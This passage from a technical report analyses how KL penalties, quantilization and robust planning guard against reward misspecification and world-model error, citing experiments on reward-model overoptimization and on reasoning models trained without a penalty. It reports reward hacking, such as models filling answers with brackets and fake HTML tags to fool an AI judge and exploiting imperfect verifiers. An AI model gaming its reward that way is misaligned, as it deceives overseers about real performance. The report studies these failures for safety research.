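Here D(a) is again the base policy's probability of the plan. Within this limit, the adversary can lower a policy's average score by at most β × KL divergence. It reaches this maximum by choosing c(a) = β × ln(density ratio), which lowers the scores of plans that the policy makes more likely than the base policy does and raises the scores of plans that it makes less likely. The policy's average score under any permitted change is therefore at least its KL-regularized score.

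With β = 5 in the running example, the adversary moves every plan's score to 1.26, down from 10 for the exploiting plans and 3 for the good plans, and up from 1 for the ordinary plans. The system therefore gains nothing by changing its policy. Brekelmans and colleagues show that this indifference is a general feature of the optimal policy. But the exploiting plans' original scores were 110 too high, and the adversary lowered them by less than 9. Even if it used its whole allowance on them, it could subtract at most 5 × ln(1,000) ≈ 35, so the actual error is far outside the set of errors that the penalty guards against.

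The inequalities given earlier also imply adversaries for the other penalties in this report. In the table, "average" and "standard deviation" refer to the base policy. The last column gives the largest average error the quantilizer's policy with q = 0.1 could have, if the designer knows only the stated fact about the running example's errors.

| Penalty | Errors the adversary may introduce | Fact about the errors | Largest average error |
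|---|---|---|---|
| k × largest density ratio | No negative errors, average at most k | Average 0.11 | 1.1 |
| λ × √χ² | Average 0, standard deviation at most λ | Average 0.11, standard deviation 3.48 | 10.5 |
| β × KL divergence | Average of exp(error/β) at most 1 | Average of exp(error/β), at the best β | 47.5 |

The quantilizer's actual average error is 1.1. (In the lower two rows, the calculation first subtracts a constant from the errors to bring them within the adversary's limits, then adds it back.) All three penalties guard against some errors in the score, whatever their cause, but they treat rare, enormous errors differently. An error of 110 in one plan out of a thousand barely affects an average, affects a standard deviation more, and dominates an exponential average. This also shows why quantilization worked in the running example and KL regularization did not.

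The converse also holds. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of possible reward functions, there is a single reward function for which maximum entropy learning produces a worst-case optimal policy. However, finding that reward function requires solving the worst-case problem.

### When the adversary changes the transitions

An adversary who alters the transition probabilities does damage by sending the system to worse states. If it can shift a probability of at most δ, the most it can take away in one step is

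γ × δ × (value of the best possible next state − value of the worst)

The loss is the same as if the reward were lowered by that amount, but the amount depends on how much less the nearby place is worth than the robot's current room. If δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99, and the room is worth 100, the possible loss near a pit worth 0 is 0.99 per step. Near another room worth 99, the possible loss from the same model error is about 0.01 per step.

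Derman and colleagues give the exact version for uncertainty sets shaped like balls. Suppose that in each state, the rewards can be off by a distance of at most α_r and the transition probabilities by at most α_P. The robust value then equals the value under the estimated model with this penalty subtracted at every step:

‖π‖ × (α_r + γ × α_P × ‖v‖)

Here ‖π‖ is the length of the vector of action probabilities in that state. It is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and about 0.71 for an even choice between two actions. ‖v‖ is the length of the vector of state values. Uncertain rewards add a term that depends only on the policy, while uncertain transitions add one that also depends on the value function, which itself depends on the penalty.

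The formula makes robust planning much faster, because the system no longer has to search for the worst model at each step. On the grid of 25 squares, planning took 0.03 seconds instead of roughly 100. However, the proof that the calculation converges requires small model errors. With 25 states, α_P must be below about 0.002 at γ = 0.99 and below about 0.022 at γ = 0.9. As with the safe horizon, looking further ahead requires a more accurate model.

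This penalty also favors policies that spread their choices, and it does not depend on how people act. It involves a base policy only if the designer defines the uncertainty set around one.

Eysenbach and Levine proved a weaker result for ordinary maximum entropy learning. This kind of learning is exactly equivalent to solving a worst-case problem when the adversary alters rewards. When the adversary alters transitions, they proved only a lower bound on the worst-case return, and the system has to train on a different, more pessimistic reward to get it. That reward uses the logarithm of the original and adds a bonus for states where the next step is unpredictable. Calculating the bonus may require a good model of the transitions, which the designer lacks, but the bonus can be ignored if every state is equally unpredictable.

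Their experiments show that the robustness comes from learning varied ways to do a task. In one task, a simulated robot pushed a puck to a goal, and the researchers added an obstacle after training. The ordinary policy had learned a single route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum entropy policy used many routes, some of which still worked. In another task, the robot inserted a peg into a hole that the researchers moved in the most harmful direction. Both policies coped with small shifts, only the maximum entropy policy coped with shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimeters, and neither coped with larger ones. The benefit appeared only when the bonus for varied actions was fairly large.

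The researchers disagree about how much this shows. Derman and colleagues call the link to uncertain transitions weak, and point out that the analysis treats errors in rewards and transitions separately, so it is unclear what happens when both are wrong. Plots in Eysenbach and Levine's paper suggest that maximum entropy learning is not robust around the reward it was trained on, and that a stronger penalty may reduce robustness. Brekelmans and colleagues find the opposite in both cases, and attribute the confusion to measuring entropy instead of divergence from a reference policy.

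### One penalty for both errors

When a system makes a single choice, one penalty can guard against errors in both the world model and the goal specification, because the set the adversary chooses from limits the size of the error in the score, whatever its cause.

Using a penalty to protect against model errors is harder when the agent plans over many steps. A penalty on actions that is the same in every state guards against the same size of loss beside a pit as in an empty room, so a penalty strong enough for the pit is needlessly strong elsewhere. The designer can make the penalty depend on the value function, as Derman and colleagues do, but those values are computed from the goal specification. If the specification omits the harm of falling into the pit, the pit gets the same value as an empty room, and the penalty gives no extra protection near it.

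Guarding only against wrong transitions isn't enough either. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* showed that a faulty reward function can reverse some rankings that a faulty world model cannot. However, an adversary who can alter rewards freely enough can imitate one who alters transitions.

Using two defenses avoids having to make one penalty do everything. Suppose that for every plan, some world model in the set is right about the outcome, and that specification errors are never negative. Let k_spec be the average specification error under the base policy. A quantilizer that ranks plans by their worst-case scores then satisfies

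average true value ≥ average worst-case score − k_spec/q

The worst-case score is at most the actual outcome's score under the specification, so prediction errors cannot make it an overestimate. The cap on density ratios limits the effect of specification errors. In the running example, k_spec is 0.0005 × 110 = 0.055, so the guarantee is 3.025 − 0.55 = 2.475, which is exactly what the system achieves.

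If the set of models is incomplete, this inequality can fail, but the quantilizer's basic limit on harm, which applies to any ranking, still holds. KL regularization gains less from the combination. With β = 5, replacing the original scores with worst-case scores raises its average true value from 0.70 to 0.99. This is still below the base policy's 1.097 because the specification-gap plans keep their score of 10.

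## What each defense costs in capability

Defenses that rely on a base policy work best on tasks that people can already do. Let p be the probability that the base policy produces an adequate plan for a task, and suppose the proxy score ranks every adequate plan above the rest. A quantilizer with q above p picks an adequate plan with probability p/q, so its designer has to lower q to p to make it succeed every time. Its expected hidden cost can then be up to 1/p times the base policy's. The search also takes longer as p falls, because finding an adequate plan takes 1/p draws on average.

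| | p = one in a hundred | p = one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Value of q for reliable success | 0.01 | 10⁻¹² |
| Limit on hidden cost, relative to the base policy | 100 times | A trillion times |
| Average number of draws | 100 | A trillion |
| KL divergence from the base policy | 4.6 nats | 27.6 nats |

A quantilizer for the easier task could be both practical and safe. If the base policy causes a catastrophe once in a billion plans, the quantilizer causes one at most once in ten million. For the harder task, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 1,000 on the probability of catastrophe, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. To guarantee a risk below 1%, the designer would have to know that the base policy causes a catastrophe less than once in 10¹⁴ plans, and no feasible test could establish that.

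Using more computers can shorten the time that a large number of draws takes. At one draw per second, a trillion draws would take one machine about 32,000 years and a million machines about 12 days. The extra machines don't make up for the weaker guarantee, because the limit on hidden harm is the same however many are used.

A factor of 1/p is less alarming when people already solve the task by trial and error. If they carry out one plan after another until one works, they carry out 1/p plans on average, and the total expected hidden cost is 1/p times that of a single plan. A quantilizer with q = p therefore has an expected hidden cost no higher than that of human trial and error. This is some reassurance for tasks that take people a hundred attempts, but not for tasks that would take a trillion, because people don't solve those by trial and error.

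*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that drawing many samples for a small improvement is probably uncompetitive with training a bigger model for longer. Its commenters suggest training a second model on the selected outputs or, if the training data include rewards, asking the model directly for behavior with a reward in the top 5%. Both avoid the repeated draws, but a trained model only approximates the top fraction, so nothing caps its density ratio. A bigger base model makes p larger, which shortens the search and tightens the bound, but it is a new base policy, so the designer has to check again how much harm it does.

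Although good plans are fairly common in the running example, the best possible quantilizer (q = 0.1) closes only 46% of the gap between the base policy's 1.097 and a good plan's 3.

### Quantilization as a limit on bits

One critic has argued that a quantilizer is equivalent to a perfect optimizer that can use only log₂(1/q) bits to describe its strategy. That is about 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and about 40 bits, or five characters of plain text, for q = 10⁻¹². To prove this, the critic has to show that each system can match the other's score, give or take a constant number of bits.

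- *The quantilizer matches the optimizer.* Suppose the base distribution favors strategies with short descriptions, so that each n-bit strategy has a probability of at least 2^−(n+c) for some constant c. This includes the optimizer's choice. A quantilizer with q = 2^−(n+c) then samples only from strategies that score at least as high.
- *The optimizer matches the quantilizer.* Use a pseudorandom number generator to produce a long numbered list of samples from the base distribution. About one sample in 2ⁿ is in the top fraction 2⁻ⁿ, so the first such sample has a number around 2ⁿ, which takes about n bits to write. The optimizer can therefore output "carry out sample number m", plus a fixed amount of code for the generator.

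The critic concluded that quantilization fails, because AI safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI's outputs and found it unsatisfactory.

The argument is useful for comparing scores, but it doesn't show that the two systems are equally dangerous. Suppose an optimizer in the running example has one bit, which it uses to choose between a good plan and an exploiting plan. It always takes the exploiting plan and averages −100, while the corresponding quantilizer, with q = 1/2, averages 1.194. The bit limit restricts how many plans the optimizer can choose from, but not how unusual those plans are. If the optimizer chooses a plan that people would never take, the plan's density ratio is infinite, however few bits the optimizer used.

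The cost bound holds again if the optimizer has to choose from 2ⁿ fresh random draws from the base policy, because this is best-of-N sampling with N = 2ⁿ. The protection then comes from the draws being the base policy's. An optimizer that can use its bits however it likes has no reason to choose from those draws, and it can do a lot of damage with a five-character command.

The first half of the argument also assumes a base distribution that favors short descriptions. Human behavior may give some short strategies almost no probability, which makes the constant c enormous. A quantilizer based on people would score lower than the optimizer on tasks where such a strategy scores best. This is a loss of capability, but the reason for using people as the base is to make such strategies unlikely.

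### True reward against distance from the base policy

For language models, researchers have measured how much true reward a given amount of drift buys. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgment. It labeled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fit the gold score:

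best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Both curves rise, peak and fall. By these formulas, the whole gain disappears when the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-n, and e² (about 7.4) times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using experiments with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

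Larger proxy models and more training data raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

In these curves, the KL divergence (in nats) needed for a given improvement depends on the method. Reinforcement learning used far more than best-of-n, though it reached a higher peak when the researchers compared the two at equal proxy scores. They also found that a KL penalty had no benefit beyond that of early stopping. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

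*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and that the system learns about these rewards only from M comparisons between pairs of responses. If every response is relevant to every prompt, then under a KL budget of K nats,

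gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2M)))

The first limit is the one given earlier for normally distributed scores. The second holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M normal draws is about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average. Aouad and colleagues also prove that well-chosen comparisons come within a constant factor of this limit, even with noisy labels.

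So a larger KL budget helps only with much more data. Multiplying the number of comparisons by 1,000 supports about 6.9 more nats. In this model, using all 27.6 nats in the table above would take about half a trillion comparisons. Real reward models can need fewer, because they generalize from one response to similar ones.

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy made possible. This peak grew roughly in proportion to √(ln M), plus a constant, where M is the number of comparisons. That formula fit much better than one based on M or √M, but there is only weak evidence that it fits better than one based on ln M. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation with clean labels and ln M explained 99.0%,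 while ln M fit slightly better with noisy labels.

They recommend a budget of about ln M and warn that a larger one risks over-optimization. The theorem shows that the extra budget is useless, but not that it is harmful. The proxy in the theorem is the best estimate possible from the data, and optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured require a proxy with worse errors.

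### Reasoning models trained without the penalty

Many developers of *reasoning models*, language models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering, have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an influential, openly published training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway. It also replaces the learned reward model, which it describes as prone to reward hacking, with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise.

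The recipe raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from near 0% to 50%. Ordinary GRPO reached 30%, and an earlier model that DeepSeek had trained from the same base reached 47% with twice as many training steps. It is unknown how much of the improvement came from removing the penalty, because the published breakdown attributes the rise from 30% to 50% to five other changes. The last of these, discarding problems that the model always or never solves, added 8 points.

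*DAPO* still limits each update by no longer rewarding an increase in a token's probability once that probability is 28% above its value in a recent version of the model. But small increases can compound over many updates, and 56 increases of 28% would make a one-in-a-million token almost certain.

*UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, follows *DAPO* in removing the penalty, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses the same kind of objective by default. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams also dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilize training.

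The same paper compares training with and without the penalty. The researchers trained two small models on grade-school math problems, using either a rule or another language model to judge the answers. They also tried *gradient regularization*, which penalizes steep gradients to steer training away from narrow peaks of the proxy reward, where they expect the proxy to be less accurate. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model actually solved.

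| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | AI judge, 0.5B model | AI judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 percentage points and the larger model's by almost nothing. With the AI judge, the larger model trained without a penalty finished far worse than it started. In such runs, the researchers saw models fill their answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, which fooled the judge even though it had the correct answer. The results for the 0.5B model are averages of three runs, while those for the 1.5B model include no measure of variation.

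Dropping the penalty therefore seems reasonable when the reward is hard to fool, but rule-based rewards have weaknesses too. On a harder set of mathematics problems, a model trained with a rule-based reward and no penalty kept improving on the easiest questions while its accuracy on the hardest group fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. The researchers regard this as a form of reward hacking, because reward is easier to obtain on easy questions.

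In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a KL penalty would not necessarily stop a model from exploiting an imperfect checker. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the penalty limits how much a model changes but not in which direction. Such exploitation is sure to stay rare only if it is rare in the reference model and the KL limit is small.

It is harder to settle whether staying near a base model prevents new abilities. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* accepts that KL regularization "limits the upside of RL", because it rules out optimal policies. In principle, though, a modest change to the penalty permits a very large change in ability. Suppose success scores 1 and failure scores 0. For the optimal KL-regularized policy to succeed half the time, the penalty weight β must be about 0.22 if the base model succeeds one time in a hundred, and about 0.036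 if it succeeds one time in a trillion. This sixfold reduction in β raises the cap on the density ratio between the policy and the base model from about 100 to about a trillion.

Training without the penalty still depends on the base model, because a system that learns only from its successes has to succeed occasionally. *DAPO* draws 16 responses to each problem. If each response has a 1% chance of being correct, at least one will be correct 15% of the time. If each has a one-in-a-trillion chance, that falls to about one in 60 billion, so the model would effectively never learn from that problem directly. Practice on easier problems may raise the chance of success on harder ones. The rise from near 0% to 50% on AIME could reflect new abilities or greater use of abilities the base model rarely showed, and the score alone can't distinguish between them.

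### What caution costs with a learned world model

Worst-case planning reduces capability in a different way, because one wrongly pessimistic model can make the system reject a good plan. Suppose the specification in the running example is correct, but one world model in the set predicts that good plans will score 0. The system then takes an ordinary plan and scores 1 instead of 3. If each model has an independent 1% chance of making this mistake, a set of 100 models has a 63% chance of containing at least one that does. Adding models to catch more exploits therefore also raises the risk of rejecting good plans.

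The capability loss is smaller if the models underrate different good plans, since the system needs only one good plan that no model rates badly. The loss is larger if the system is pessimistic about everything outside the training data. In the River Swim experiment, though, worst-case planning barely reduced typical return.

In recent work on recoverability, Chen and colleagues found that caution during data collection can reduce capability. They compared RECON, which adds an explorer during training, with CMIL, an earlier method whose cautious policy collects all the data itself. The table gives average return for Hopper and Walker, and the success rate for the other tasks. "Delay" means the researchers added a delay that was not in the policy's training.

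| Task | CMIL, normal | RECON, normal | CMIL, delay | RECON, delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 906 | 909 | 409 | 596 |
| Walker | 421 | 594 | 133 | 185 |
| Drawer | 100 | 100 | 95 | 97 |
| Faucet | 30 | 70 | 5 | 85 |
| Handle | 75 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Hammer | 0 | 2.5 | 8 | 26 |
| U-Maze | 40 | 45 | 37 | 44 |
| PointMaze | 41 | 100 | 30 | 100 |

The share of attempts that failed because of cautious collection ranged from zero to more than half. In PointMaze, the cautious policy gathered little data around one turn, so it had not learned to recover when its momentum carried it into the wall. With RECON, the world model's prediction errors on expert behavior fell by 7% to 38% in six tasks and stayed about the same in the other two.

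An explorer that sought out everything uncertain, without the recoverability condition, did worse later in training, most clearly on Walker and PointMaze. Each result averages only three training runs. RECON also did slightly worse than CMIL in a few other tests with added disturbances. The experiment doesn't measure how much cautious planning reduces capability, because both methods used it.

### Modest improvements and the incentive to go further

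Quantilization is meant for tasks that need only light selection, and many useful tasks are of this kind. If one in ten or one in a hundred human attempts is good enough, the search takes little compute. The guarantee is also still meaningful, provided disasters are rare enough under the base policy that a hundredfold increase in their probability would be acceptable.

Some hard tasks also break down into easy steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps and people get each one right a quarter of the time, so they complete the whole task about once in a trillion attempts. A system that can check each step before moving on needs about 4 draws per step, or 80 in all. If the steps are independent and their harms add up, the limit on harm also falls from a trillion times the base policy's harm to 4 times, but it stays at a trillion times for harm that requires one exact sequence of steps. This requires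 a reliable check for every step, which research problems often lack.

Developers who compete on measured performance have a reason to loosen any limit that lowers it. In the running example, lowering q too far raised the proxy score while the true value collapsed, so a developer who saw only the score would do it. The loosening of the KL penalty in reasoning models fits this pattern, although it may have been justified where a reliable rule scored the answers.

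A limit can also weaken while the method still appears to include one. With *reference resets*, developers keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the base policy with the current model. This raised one model's win rate on a summarization task from 62% to 78%. The gradient regularization paper shows that the optimal policy after i rounds is the same as with the original base policy and a penalty of β/i. In the running example, starting from β = 10, the average true value would be 0.99 after one round, −5.8 after five and −83 after ten. (The researchers found that simply lowering β did not work as well in training, so the improvement had another source too.)

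Gradient regularization is easier to justify commercially, even to a developer interested only in accuracy, because it gave better results than no penalty in all four columns of the mathematics table. However, it does not limit how far the model moves from people's behavior, and the researchers warn that it could lead a model toward a broad but wrong peak of the proxy reward.
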